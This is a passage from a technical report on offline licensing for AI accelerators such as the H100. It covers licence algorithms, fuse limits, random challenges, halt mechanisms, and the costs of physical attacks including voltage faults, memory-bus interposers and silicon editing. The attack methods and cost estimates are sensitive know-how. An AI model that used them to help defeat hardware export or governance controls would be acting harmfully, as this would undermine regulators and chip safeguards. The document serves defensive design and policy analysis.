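The H100 also passed independent validation under FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, according to Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*. It was validated at Level 2, the second of four levels, which requires that tampering leave evidence but doesn't require strong resistance to it. The validation makes NVIDIA's claims about cryptography more credible, but it doesn't establish that the GPU could protect a usage record from the GPU's owner.

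Petrie is right about verified boot, and about rollback protection for at least part of the firmware. But the product brief doesn't show that today's H100 could store a licence record, and if the chip lacks the fuses for one, a firmware update can't add them.

### AMD Platform Secure Boot

AMD sells server processors with a feature that can permanently tie each one to a single server manufacturer. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention this kind of restriction as one way CPU vendors establish that their hardware is trustworthy.

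An AMD EPYC processor contains a small security processor that starts before the main cores. If a server maker turns on Platform Secure Boot, the server's firmware sets fuses in the EPYC processor that record a hash of the maker's public key. The security processor then runs only start-up firmware that this key verifies. The change is permanent, so the EPYC processor can't start in another manufacturer's server.

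Dell turned the feature on by default in many of its EPYC servers, and Lenovo has used it too. It became controversial in 2020, when buyers of used processors found that some chips worked only in one brand of server. Dealers now often label processors as locked or unlocked. No cheap, general way to unlock them appears to be public.

This is strong evidence that fuses can enforce a restriction on expensive processors after they leave the chip factory. The lock survives resale and needs no connection to the manufacturer. But in 2024 researchers at IOActive reported that several PC makers had failed to configure the feature properly. A restriction on accelerators would need someone to check that the manufacturer had set the right fuses on every chip.

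The AMD lock is also much simpler than a usage limit. The processor compares firmware with a key that never changes, so it doesn't need a clock, a meter or a rewritable record. Owners can also easily live with the lock by buying a matching server. The owner of a banned accelerator has no such option and would have far more reason to pay for an attack.

### Intel On Demand

Intel introduced On Demand with its fourth-generation Xeon server processors in 2023. Some of these processors had specialised circuits, for tasks such as compression and encryption, that stayed off until the customer bought a licence.

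The customer first loaded a certificate containing the key for checking licences, then a signed file to activate a particular feature. The processor checked the file and stored it in its own non-volatile memory. The feature became available after a full restart. Software could also read a signed record of which features were active. Intel also offered a version in which customers paid according to use.

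On Demand is the closest of these products to Petrie's proposal, because the processor itself checks a signed licence and retains it when the power is off. It shows that a major manufacturer could build these functions into an ordinary server processor and provide the software and sales system to support them.

Intel seems to have abandoned the On Demand scheme. It archived the software's public repository in late 2025, though it may still honour existing licences. Intel had tried something similar in 2010, selling a $50 code that unlocked features in a cheap desktop processor. It ended that programme the next year after customers objected to paying for circuits they already owned.

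Neither failure resulted from a known break in the licence check, but this is weak evidence that the check would withstand a determined owner. Customers had less to gain from breaking it, since unlocking a compression circuit saves some money, while unlocking an accelerator could let a banned company train a large model. A lost licence file or a bug in the check could also halt a data centre, because an accelerator with no valid compute licence would stop, whereas a Xeon with no On Demand licence still ran ordinary programs.

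### NVIDIA's cryptocurrency mining limiter

NVIDIA designed its mining limiter to slow one kind of computation while leaving the rest alone. In early 2021 people were buying gaming GPUs to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, and gamers couldn't find cards. NVIDIA launched the GeForce RTX 3060 that February with a limiter that recognised Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed. NVIDIA said the driver, the GPU and the card's firmware authenticated one another, so users couldn't simply remove the limit.

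NVIDIA accidentally removed the RTX 3060's mining limit within weeks. In March it released a test driver, version 470.05, which contained internal development code and let many of the cards mine at full speed. NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it. The driver had a genuine signature, and the cards already sold had no way to reject it.

NVIDIA could fix the problem only on new cards. In May 2021 it began shipping a revised RTX 3060 that required a newer driver, and it added limiters to new versions of several faster cards. Rollback protection could have blocked the leaked driver on the original cards only if those cards had enforced a minimum driver version and their owners had let NVIDIA raise that minimum.

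Miners also got around the limiter without that driver. By August 2021, a program called NBMiner let them mine at about 70% of full speed on the limited cards. In May 2022, NiceHash, a mining company, released software that removed the limit on most of them. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, which removed the main reason for the limiter.

The limiter had to distinguish mining from games and other permitted work, so miners could try to disguise their programs. Petrie expects a compute licence to be simpler because it would limit all work on the chip equally. That design would avoid the disguise problem, but it wouldn't prevent a mistake like the March release, in which the manufacturer signed and published a file without the restriction. An accelerator maker could make the same mistake with a licence check, and a single copied file might then unlock every chip that accepted it.

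## How offline licensing would work on existing chips

A manufacturer could write several kinds of restriction into firmware, and they differ mainly in what the chip has to remember.

| Restriction | Verified boot | Rollback protection | Secure storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed performance cap, such as a maximum clock speed | Yes | Yes, if an uncapped or faulty release exists | Only for the key hash and the minimum firmware version |
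| Location condition, such as refusing to run outside a permitted country | Yes | Yes | Also a device secret, so the chip can prove that it sent the answer |
| Renewable licence | Yes | Yes | Also an identity number and a record of used licences |

A fixed cap needs no record of use because the limit never changes. But it slows approved customers as well as smugglers. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) criticises export controls on similar grounds, because they permanently limit a chip's performance and so don't help people who want to run advanced AI at full speed and slow it only when necessary.

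A renewable licence lets a regulator decide every few days or weeks whether a chip should keep working, but the chip has to keep a record of which licences it has already used.

### Petrie's algorithm

A licence in Petrie's 2024 design is a small file that the chip itself reads, and has nothing to do with the export licence a company needs to ship the chip. It has four fields:

- the device ID of the one chip it is for
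- a licence ID, which rises with each new licence for that chip
- the number of clock cycles it allows
- the regulator's signature over the other three

The public key for checking that signature is inside the firmware, so verified boot stops the owner from replacing it. Storing the key there uses no fuses, and the manufacturer can replace it with an update if someone steals the regulator's private key. But whoever signs the firmware can also replace the regulator by swapping in a different key. O'Gara and colleagues would put the key in memory that nobody can modify, which would prevent such a swap but also make a stolen key harder to replace.

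The chip keeps track of two numbers. R is the highest licence ID it has used, and belongs in secure storage. A is the remaining allowance, which sits in working memory and starts at 0 when the power comes on. After verified boot, the chip follows these steps:

1. Look for a licence in local memory.
2. Accept it only if d = D, i > R, 0 < c ≤ L and Verify(K, H(d, i, c), s) = valid.
3. If no licence passes, send an error message asking for one, and refuse to compute until it arrives.
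4. If a licence passes, set R to i and add c to A.
5. Compute, subtracting clock cycles from A. When A reaches 0, halt and go back to step 1.

Here d, i, c and s are the licence's four fields, D is the chip's own ID, K is the regulator's public key, and L is an upper limit on the allowance. Petrie asks only that the allowance be "reasonable (e.g., not negative)", and a fixed maximum is one way to implement this. The check guards against the regulator's mistakes, since an owner can't change the allowance without invalidating the signature. If a bug produced an allowance of −1, a chip that read it as an unsigned 64-bit number would allow about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ cycles, enough for more than 300 years.

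Suppose chip 7041 has used licences 1 to 3, so R is 3. If the owner loads licence 3 again, the chip refuses it because 3 isn't greater than 3. If the owner copies licence 4 from chip 7042, the device ID is wrong. If the owner edits the ID, the signature no longer matches. Only licence 4 for chip 7041 works, and then R becomes 4. The licence files can stay in ordinary flash, because an owner gains nothing by restoring a used one.

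O'Gara and colleagues describe a chip that rejects any licence ID lower than the last one it used. Taken literally, that rule would let the chip accept the latest licence repeatedly, because its ID equals the recorded one. They also number each operator's licences in a single sequence, which would waste fuses on a chip that stores R as a number of blown fuses. An operator with 1,000 chips would receive licences 0 to 999 in the first round, and the chip with licence 999 would need 999 fuses.

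The regulator should therefore number each chip's licences separately. It would be safer still for the chip to accept only a licence numbered R + 1, so that one numbered 100 by mistake couldn't use up 100 fuses at once. If a licence file got lost on the way, the regulator could send it again.

As with the prepaid blocks of hours, the chip has to record the licence in step 4 before it adds the allowance. It should also read the fuse back to make sure it has blown. Petrie (2025) notes that writing to antifuses depends on an external high-voltage source, which an attacker might disable. A chip that didn't check would then keep accepting the same licence indefinitely.

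### What the meter counts

Petrie's meter counts clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's circuits. Every AI chip can count them, and the count closely tracks running time, which is easy to specify in a regulation. A cycle count can't distinguish a week of weather simulation from one of AI training, but Petrie's scheme doesn't need that distinction because it would only turn the whole chip on or off.

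O'Gara and colleagues list alternatives from RAND's study, including arithmetic operations, memory traffic, traffic between chips and energy. These would let a regulator limit one kind of work more than another. Limiting traffic between chips, for example, would mostly affect training that is spread over many accelerators. But a selective meter gives owners a reason to move their work to whatever it doesn't count. A chip can multiply matrices with either its floating-point or its integer circuits, so a licence that counted only floating-point operations would encourage owners to use the integer circuits. O'Gara and colleagues suggest counting several things at once, which would also help to reveal tampering with a meter.

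*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a central authority set quotas in floating-point operations. This unit helps regulators because a given quota allows the same amount of arithmetic on every chip. Newer accelerators do more work in each clock cycle, so a regulator that counted cycles would need a different allowance for each model.

Cycles also don't correspond exactly to days. An owner who runs the chip at half speed makes the licence last twice as long, but gets no extra computing. Petrie doesn't specify whether idle cycles count. Counting them would be simpler and harder to cheat, though owners would use up their licences even while the chip did nothing. If only busy cycles counted, a lightly used chip could keep running on one licence for months after the regulator had decided to stop it.

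### Licence length and spare fuses

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. The PCIe version of the H100 has a boost clock, its highest normal speed, of 1.755 GHz. Running constantly at that speed, it would use up the licence in less than a week:

10¹⁵ ÷ (1.755 × 10⁹ per second) ≈ 570,000 seconds ≈ 6.6 days

Petrie proposes recording used licences in the chip's few spare fuses. If each licence takes one fuse, 100 fuses would last about 660 days. After that the chip couldn't record another licence, and under this design it would never compute again. For 100 fuses to last five years, each licence would have to cover about 18 days, or 2.8 × 10¹⁵ cycles.

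| Licences the fuses can record | Licence length needed for five years | Cycles per licence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 183 days | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| 33 | 55 days | 8.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 18 days | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| 300 | 6 days | 9.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1,826 | 1 day | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ |

The row for 33 licences assumes the designer has 100 fuses and uses three for each step, in case some don't blow. The last row needs more spare fuses than Petrie expects on existing chips, but a new chip could have room for them. One variant in Petrie's 2025 design sets aside 2,000 antifuse bits for daily licences over five years.

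Longer licences delay the effect of the regulator's decisions, because the regulator cannot cancel a licence that a chip has already accepted and can only decline to issue the next one. A chip that has just started an 18-day licence will keep computing for 18 days. Petrie would also like chips to hold several licences so that renewals don't interrupt work. Two spare 18-day licences would extend the delay to almost eight weeks.

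Chips could do a lot of computing before their licences expired. An H100 PCIe card can perform about 750 trillion 16-bit operations a second at its peak, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 10,000 cards with fresh 18-day licences could still perform almost 5 × 10²⁴ operations after the regulator stopped issuing new ones. That is about half the 10²⁵-operation threshold at which, as Ansari explains, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. With 6.6-day licences, the figure would be about 1.7 × 10²⁴.

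An 18-day delay seems acceptable for making stolen chips worthless, since a thief gets at most a few weeks of use. It is much less suitable for an emergency. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes offline licensing as a "pause button" that governments could press by refusing renewals, but on a chip with 100 spare fuses, the pause could take 18 days to take effect.

The fuses limit how short licences can be more than the paperwork does, which is probably manageable. O'Gara and colleagues ask how a scheme would cope with hundreds of thousands of chips. For 100,000 chips, 18-day licences would mean issuing about 5,500 files a day, and 6.6-day licences about 15,000. An ordinary server could sign that many small files in minutes, provided that the regulator approves whole fleets at once instead of reviewing each chip.

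### What a restart costs

The remaining allowance is in working memory, so it is lost when the power goes off. Petrie accepts this because preserving the allowance would require rewritable memory that the owner can't alter.

An approved owner can ask for more allowance to replace what is lost in a restart, but can't replace the fuse. Suppose a chip has 100 spare fuses and 18-day licences, and restarts once a month for maintenance. Each month it uses one full licence and loses part of another, so its fuses last a little over four years instead of five. With weekly restarts they would last less than two years. A fault that made the chip restart every day would use them up in just over three months.

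Saving the balance in outside flash before a planned shutdown wouldn't help. To stop the owner from restoring the same balance repeatedly, the chip would have to blow a fuse each time it resumed, just as it does when it opens a new licence.

Intruders could also use restarts to harm honest owners. In Petrie's design, the chip looks for an unused licence every time it starts. An intruder who got into a data centre and restarted its accelerators a hundred times could use up every stored licence and, if the owner kept supplying more, every fuse. The firmware could reduce this risk by waiting for a real job before opening a licence, and by requiring a delay after opening a few in a row.

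The number of licences lost also depends on which processor keeps the count. If the meter were part of GSP-RM, the management firmware that the driver loads, restarting the driver might lose a licence even if the power had stayed on. A meter in the separate security processor, the FSP, might keep its count through a driver restart, but NVIDIA hasn't published whether the FSP has the memory for the meter or can read the counters it would need.

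### A random challenge in place of a record

Petrie has a fallback for chips with no secure memory to spare. Instead of checking a licence against a stored record, the chip asks the regulator a question that it has never asked before:

1. At start-up, the chip generates a random number r and keeps it in working memory.
2. The owner sends r and the device ID to the regulator.
3. If the regulator approves, it signs r together with the device ID and an allowance, and the owner passes the answer back to the chip.
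4. The chip checks the signature, the ID and r, deletes r, and adds the allowance.

An old answer contains an old r, so the chip doesn't need a record of past licences. But it must delete r after accepting an answer, or the owner could load the same answer twice without restarting.

The random numbers have to be long and unpredictable. With 128 bits, repeats are not a concern. Petrie's 2025 paper, which makes random challenges the main method for redesigned chips, estimates the chance that a new number matches any of 36 trillion earlier licences at about 10⁻²⁵. A weak random number generator would be much more dangerous. If it started from the same internal state at every power-on, the chip would issue the same challenge each time, and one saved answer would unlock it indefinitely.

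This version removes the trade-off between licence length and fuse use. Licences could last a day, and restarts wouldn't use up any fuses. It also makes hoarding licences harder, because an owner can't collect responses to challenges the chip hasn't generated yet. The owner could still load one response after another and build up a large allowance, so the firmware should cap the total.

The drawback is that no chip can start without the regulator. After a power cut, a data centre with 50,000 accelerators would have to send 50,000 requests before it could resume work, and an isolated site would need someone to carry the messages in and out. If the regulator's servers were down, every restarted chip would stay idle until they recovered. Petrie (2025) suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or physical delivery as backups, but a longer licence helps only the chips that stay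 on.

Combining the two versions might work better than using either alone. A chip could use random challenges for ordinary renewals and keep its few spare fuses for stored licences, which its owner would open only when the regulator is out of reach. With 100 fuses, it could handle 100 such emergencies. This would deliberately give owners a small stockpile of licences, and none of the published designs works out the details.

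### Copied, borrowed and hoarded licences

The device ID stops an owner from copying one licence to thousands of chips, if the ID is unique and the owner can't change it. For chips that have secure memory but no such ID, Petrie suggests generating a random ID and storing it there. A regulator would then need a trustworthy list of which IDs belong to which buyers. Without one, an owner could, for example, register invented IDs and request licences for chips that don't exist, though no real chip would accept those licences.

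A matching ID shows that the licence is for this chip, but not who is using the chip or where. A front company could buy 1,000 accelerators legally, ship them to a banned customer, and keep applying for licences and forwarding the files. Every check in the algorithm would pass. Petrie acknowledges that smuggled chips would need false applications, and relies on random inspections to discover that chips are missing, after which the regulator would stop issuing licences for them. Offline licensing therefore makes smuggling riskier, because the smuggler has to keep submitting false applications instead of a single false export form. Someone still has to detect the false applications, and a location check could help with that.

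Owners might also save up licences while approvals are easy to get. To prevent this, Petrie proposes that the regulator demand a signed attestation report showing that the chip has used its earlier licences before issuing more. If the regulator has issued licences up to number 12 and the report shows that R is 12, the chip has none left in reserve. The regulator could then send number 13 and wait for the next report.

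That works only if the chip's report gains a new field for R. This approach also conflicts with Petrie's wish to let chips hold several licences, so the regulator has to choose how large a reserve to allow. An expiry date in each licence would be simpler but would again require a trustworthy clock.

An owner can get round the reporting rule by stockpiling switched-off chips instead of licence files. Someone with 10,000 accelerators could leave half of them off, each with one unopened licence. When approvals stopped, those 5,000 chips could still run for 18 days. The regulator might notice that the idle chips' reports hadn't changed for months and ask why.

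### Escaping the count or the halt

The allowance limits a chip only if the firmware keeps checking the meter against it. Petrie warns that owners may find a way to use the chip without triggering these checks, and recommends tying the checks to operations that happen often and are hard to disable.

Checking the allowance on a timer, run by one of the GPU's control processors, would be safer than checking it whenever the host computer submits a new job. A GPU program can start once and then keep fetching more work from memory, so it could run for months after a single check. If the timer triggered a check once a second, an owner could overrun a 10¹⁵-cycle licence by less than two cycles in a million.

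The firmware must also be able to stop work that is already running. Petrie says little about this, except that the defence will depend on how the chip halts. A halt that relied on the driver would not be secure, because the driver runs on the owner's computer and the owner could alter it. The control processor would have to stop the computing units itself, for example by cutting their clock or holding them in reset.

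An owner might then try to crash the control processor after starting a long job, so that nothing could stop the job. Engineers guard against this kind of failure with a watchdog timer, a simple circuit that shuts something down unless the firmware resets it every few seconds. With a watchdog on the computing units, crashing the firmware would stop the chip. Petrie's 2025 design follows the same principle, since each of its circuits blocks work by default and permits it only after recent authorisation.

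It is not publicly known whether the H100 has a timer and a shut-off that firmware could use in this way. This may be the largest technical gap in the 2024 proposal. The licence checks use ordinary cryptography, but the halt depends on details of the chip that only NVIDIA can supply.

Moving the check into hardware can close some of these gaps. In *WADJET*, El-Hadedy (2026) built a gate between a processor and a small AI accelerator that is the only route to the accelerator's controls. Each job consists of 12 settings, including the data's location, the matrix sizes and a start signal. A separate board approves the job by encrypting and authenticating all 12 settings together with a sequence number. The gate passes nothing to the accelerator until it has verified the whole job. It accepts only a sequence number higher than the last one it accepted, and it marks the approval as used before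 starting the accelerator.

El-Hadedy tested the gate with the workload of a small language model on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. The gate let through all 21,000 jobs that the separate board had approved, blocked all 14,700 that had been changed or resent, and added about ten microseconds to each start. El-Hadedy also proved mathematically that the circuit's release logic is correct for all inputs.

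The gate uses nearly the same rule as Petrie's licence ID, so it is good evidence that the rule works in hardware and adds little overhead. But it doesn't show that the rule would be secure against the chip's owner. A reset clears the gate's key and its memory of past jobs, so El-Hadedy assumes that untrusted software cannot reset the gate, and excludes physical attacks. An accelerator's owner could reset it by turning the power off and on. Approving every job would also be impractical for a distant regulator, since one pass of the test model required 210 jobs. A licence for a quantity of work avoids approving each job, but it needs a meter and a timer, which El-Hadedy's gate does not.

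### RAND's version slows the chip to 1%

In Petrie's design, the chip halts when its allowance runs out, and CNAS (2024) also proposes blocking chips that lack a current licence. In RAND's version of offline licensing, as Ansari reports it, the GPU instead drops to 1% of its computing performance.

Slowing a chip to 1% of its normal performance when a licence renewal fails is much gentler on an honest owner than halting it. The chip can still run diagnostics, save unfinished work and accept a new licence. Halts are especially disruptive in large training runs, because thousands of chips work in step and the rest may have to wait for one that stops. If each renewal had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing by mistake, a cluster of 10,000 chips would lose an average of one chip per round of renewals. A slowdown to 1% would also stall the run, but the operator would have a chance to save it. *Hardware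 Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* considers a full shutdown too drastic for many threats, partly because it disrupts other work on the same system.

An unlicensed chip running at 1% of full speed is nearly useless to a smuggler, but 10,000 unlicensed H100s would still match 100 licensed ones, indefinitely. A training run that takes 10,000 chips a month at full speed would take them more than eight years at 1%. The same hardware could still run a trained model for a modest number of users.

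The slowdown also has to affect every useful capability of the chip. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a chip could restrict just one capability, such as memory transfers. Owners would then look for programs that needed little of it. The firmware could avoid this by stopping the whole chip for 990 milliseconds in every second, but it would then need the same reliable shut-off as a complete halt and would have to use it once a second. The 1% version is therefore less disruptive for customers than a complete halt, but no easier to secure.

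A regulator could combine the two by allowing a day at 1% and then a full halt. The chip would have to enforce the one-day limit in the same way as it enforces a licence's limit. Otherwise, an owner could get another day each time by restarting the chip.

According to Ansari, RAND compared its scheme with Intel On Demand, which it considered commercially viable. The pay-per-use version, which Intel offered through server companies such as HPE and Lenovo, was the closest match to a metered licence. But Intel now appears to have dropped the whole product, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel has also removed most of the product's documents from its website.

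### What has been built by December 2026

Parts of the scheme exist separately. NVIDIA's GPUs check firmware signatures and count clock cycles, and H100s can sign attestation reports. Offline licence delivery is also routine for some software. Administrators of isolated sites can download licences from NVIDIA's portal and upload them by hand to an on-site licence server. These licences cover software products, but the GPU's firmware doesn't enforce them.

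Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated an AI accelerator that accepts a signed licence, records it, counts down and stops. In April 2026 Ansari rated hardware off-switches as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes, and repeated an earlier assessment that no functional prototypes of on-chip mechanisms existed. El-Hadedy's gate, from November, is the closest test since then. Petrie's estimate that a proof of concept would take three months is still untested.

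Verified boot keeps outside researchers from installing experimental licensing firmware on an H100, because the chip runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. A university could imitate the scheme in the driver and learn how often renewals fail or how much allowance is lost to restarts, but that wouldn't show whether an owner could break the scheme. O'Gara and colleagues suggest starting with FPGAs to test protections against tampering when chip designers won't cooperate, and El-Hadedy's work shows how much one researcher can do with them. However, tests on an FPGA can't establish how many spare fuses an H100 has or whether the H100's firmware can stop a running job.

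## What physical attacks cost and whether they scale

A licence check in firmware works only if the chip carries out its instructions correctly. An owner with physical access to the chip can try to defeat the check by disturbing the chip while the check runs, intercepting signals between chips, or altering the silicon. Petrie acknowledged in 2024 that firmware-based licensing would be vulnerable to such attacks, but suggested that they might need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

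Editing a chip's silicon is expensive and hard to scale, but hobbyists have made attacks on a chip's power supply cheap enough to sell as add-on boards for games consoles.

### How the attacks work

Fault injection means briefly disturbing a chip, for example by changing its supply voltage or aiming a laser at it, so that it makes a mistake. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe the most common version against verified boot, in which the attacker replaces the firmware and then disturbs the voltage while the chip is checking the signature. A chip without protection may treat the check as passed. The attack doesn't require the signing key or a bug in the checking code.

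Bus interception targets the wires between chips. A small device on those wires, called an interposer, can record or change the data they carry. It cannot access data that stays inside a chip, so it is most useful when a processor stores secret data in separate memory modules.

An electron microscope can image a chip's circuits, which might let an attacker recover a stored key. An attacker might also disconnect a licence check using a focused ion beam, which can cut wires or deposit new ones.

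| Attack | Target | Equipment cost | Success rate | Work for each chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage fault | A check as it runs | Hundreds of dollars in published attacks | Often low per attempt, but attempts can repeat automatically | A fault at every start |
| Laser fault | A check as it runs | Often tens of thousands of dollars or more | Varies by chip | Opening the package and aiming the laser |
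| Bus interception | Data between chips | $50 to $1,000 | Worked on the servers tested, with no rate for large fleets | Fitting an interposer, unless one stolen key works everywhere |
| Imaging | A stored secret | Hundreds of thousands of dollars or more | Varies, and usually destroys the chip | None if every chip has the same secret |
| Silicon editing | A circuit | Often millions of dollars | Unknown for leading-edge accelerators | One or more precise edits |

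Attackers need to find a working attack only once for each model of chip. O'Gara and colleagues note that electron microscopes and ion-beam machines are getting cheaper. But newer chips have smaller features and more layers of metal, which makes a particular circuit harder to find and reach.

### Voltage faults on processors and consoles

In 2021 researchers at the Technical University of Berlin used voltage faults against the security processor in AMD's EPYC server chips, which enforces Platform Secure Boot. The faults made the boot ROM accept a public key that wasn't AMD's, so the processor ran the researchers' firmware. The attack worked on three generations of EPYC and exposed secrets that let the researchers forge attestation reports. AMD couldn't change the boot ROM in chips it had already sold. In 2023 an overlapping team used similar faults against a TPM that AMD builds into its processors.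 They needed about $200 of parts and two to three hours with the machine.

When many people want the same attack, sellers can package it cheaply, as happened with games consoles. In 2011 hobbyists published a fault attack on Microsoft's Xbox 360. Individual attempts often failed, so sellers offered an add-on board that repeated the attack until it succeeded. The boards cost tens of dollars, and repair shops fitted them for customers.

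An attack can therefore be unreliable on each attempt and still work on nearly every chip. Suppose an attempt takes 10 seconds and succeeds 1% of the time. The average wait is:

10 seconds ÷ 0.01 = 1,000 seconds ≈ 17 minutes

An accelerator may run for weeks between restarts, so its owner would hardly notice a 17-minute delay. A fault during verified boot also achieves more than a fault during one licence check, because modified firmware can skip every later check.

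Careful design can hold off such attacks for a long time. Microsoft built the Xbox One, released in 2013, to withstand physical attacks by its owners. The original model's boot ROM held out until early 2026, when the researcher Markus Gaasedelen defeated it with voltage faults. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an accelerator stays in use for about three years, so twelve years of protection would be more than enough to cover its service life.

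### The memory-bus attacks of 2025

Confidential computing relies on the processor encrypting what it writes to memory. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, reports that two teams defeated this protection in 2025 on servers with DDR4 memory. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue developed the WireTap attack, and a team from KU Leuven and Birmingham developed Battering RAM. Their interposers cost between $50 and $1,000.

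In October, *TEE.fail* extended the method to DDR5, the newer type of memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025). Because the processor's encryption turned the same data at the same address into the same pattern every time, the researchers could build a dictionary that matched patterns to data (Intel, 2025). They used it to recover secret keys. The attack takes about three minutes but also requires control of the operating system's kernel, according to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025). An intruder would have to gain that control, but a server's owner already has it.

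Intel responded that its protection still does not cover physical attacks of this type. A regulator who used the same protection against an owner would be relying on it to stop attacks that Intel does not claim it can stop.

The researchers also used the stolen keys to undermine NVIDIA's confidential computing, which could let an attacker run AI workloads without the promised protections. But the keys came from CPUs, and the researchers didn't report taking a key from a GPU or changing its firmware. An H100's main memory is also inside its package, where an interposer in a memory socket can't reach it. The attack therefore wouldn't let an owner escape a licence check on the GPU. It does mean a regulator shouldn't trust a server's CPU to report which GPU is doing the work.

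### Evidence from accelerators

Nobody appears to have publicly used a physical attack to run unsigned firmware on an H100 or a Blackwell GPU. This is only weak evidence that the chips are secure, because they are expensive to experiment on and their owners have had little reason to attack them. In the closest public result on NVIDIA hardware, from 2021, researchers used voltage faults to run their own code during start-up on the Tegra X2, a processor for cars and robots. Faults may be harder to control on a GPU that draws 700 watts, but no public test has established this.

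Ansari cites RAND's conclusion that the H100's security features, which NVIDIA designed for sharing hardware among cloud customers, don't protect the GPU itself from physical attack.

Altering GPUs in bulk is already a business. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for AI data centres. The workers didn't have to defeat a security check, but fitting add-on boards to thousands of accelerators would require similar skills.

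### The cost for 10 chips and for 10,000

Let R be the one-time research cost, c the cost of working on each chip, f the share of chips that the work ruins, and P the price of a chip. To finish with N working chips, an attacker has to start with N ÷ (1 − f). The extra cost of each unlocked chip, including replacements for the ruined ones, is:

R/N + (c + fP)/(1 − f)

The value used for P, $30,000 for an H100, is a 2023 price given in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). The other figures here are assumptions, because nobody has published measurements for accelerators.

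- **Voltage faults:** $2 million for research, $500 to make and fit an add-on board, and 2% of chips ruined.
- **Silicon editing:** $10 million for research, $20,000 for each chip, and 30% ruined. The $20,000 covers two days on a $2 million ion-beam machine that the attacker pays off over 300 working days, plus labour and repackaging.
- **A secret shared by every chip:** $10 million to extract it once, then $10 to use it on each chip, with none ruined.

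| Attack | Cost per unlocked chip, for 10 chips | Cost per unlocked chip, for 10,000 chips | Share of a $30,000 chip's price, for 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage faults | $201,000 | $1,320 | 4% |
| Silicon editing | $1,041,000 | $42,400 | 141% |
| Shared secret | $1,000,000 | $1,010 | 3% |

None of these attacks is worthwhile for ten chips unless the attacker values the chips at far more than their price. Beyond about 70 chips, voltage faults cost less per chip than a new H100. At 10,000 chips, the faults would have to ruin nearly half the chips before the cost reached $30,000 each. Petrie's claim therefore looks wrong for voltage faults on chips without strong protection against them.

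The claim is stronger for silicon editing. Unlocking 10,000 chips would take about 14,300 edits, or a year's work for 95 ion-beam machines. Ansari calls this kind of work economically implausible even for a state. That may be too strong, because the clandestine project Petrie imagined in 2025 has a billion dollars for 10,000 chips, or $100,000 per chip, and on these assumptions could afford the editing. Assembling 95 machines and their operators in secret would probably be harder than paying for them.

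If every chip holds the same secret, an attacker has to extract it only once. Extracting it might be as hard as editing a chip, but spread over a million chips, the cost falls to $20 each. This could happen if a regulator authenticated licences with one secret key stored in every accelerator. Licences with public-key signatures avoid the problem.

As with the Raspberry Pi antifuses, giving each chip its own secret limits the damage from a stolen key, but the key could still be useful on another chip. O'Gara and colleagues describe an owner who copies a chip's key to a second chip in a permitted country. The second chip then answers location checks for the first.

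Someone can also leak a shared secret without touching the hardware. Petrie and Aarne consider a design in which tampering destroys the key that decrypts a chip's firmware. If every chip uses the same firmware, one employee who leaks an unencrypted copy could make all the tampered chips usable again.

### Repeating the checks

A designer can make a chip repeat an important check so that a single fault isn't enough to get past it. If each fault succeeds 1% of the time and the attacker needs two during the same boot, the chance of success per attempt falls to 0.01%. At 10 seconds an attempt, the average time to succeed rises from 17 minutes to 28 hours. A third check would raise it to almost four months.

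These figures assume that each fault succeeds or fails independently. If the chip runs the same code at predictable times, fault settings that defeat one check may defeat them all. Random delays make this harder, and a detector can reset the chip when it senses a disturbance.

On chips already sold, a firmware update could add repeated checks to the licence code but not to the boot ROM. An attacker would then concentrate on the boot ROM, and the extra licence checks would never run.

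### Thousands of checks on one chip

Petrie's 2025 design spreads the licence check across thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, in a new chip. Each block controls something the chip needs, such as part of its addition circuitry or a switch that directs data. Each also needs its own licence, which it requests with a random challenge. An owner who bypassed a few blocks would still have a chip that produced wrong answers.

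Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures. For 10,000 blocks, that comes to:

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the blocks would use about 0.5% of them.

The design is strongest against silicon editing. If an attacker had to alter 1,000 blocks, and each edit had a 99% chance of leaving the chip intact, the chip would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving them all (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). Petrie also proposes putting the security transistors right beside the circuits they control, and notes that the latest chips have features smaller than common ion-beam machines can resolve.

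Having many blocks helps less against voltage faults, because one disturbance can affect many blocks at once. Petrie proposes that each block run its check at a random time and reset its allowance when it detects a fault. Without the reset, an attacker could unlock a few blocks with each attempt until every block had an allowance.

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough once designers add fault detectors and prevent the circuit from leaking information through its power use. If each block had to be five times as large, 10,000 of them would take up 2.5% of an H100's transistors. That would be a real cost to the manufacturer but probably not a decisive one. A design flaw would be more serious, because all 10,000 copies would contain it. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs on each chip, including some that use no cryptography.

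Nobody can add these blocks to an H100 that already exists, and Petrie offers a design, not a tested chip.

### Enclosures and flexible guarantees

A designer can also put a physical barrier around the accelerator. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish a tamper-evident enclosure, which lets an inspector see that someone has interfered with it, from a tamper-respondent one, which reacts by deleting keys or disabling the chip.

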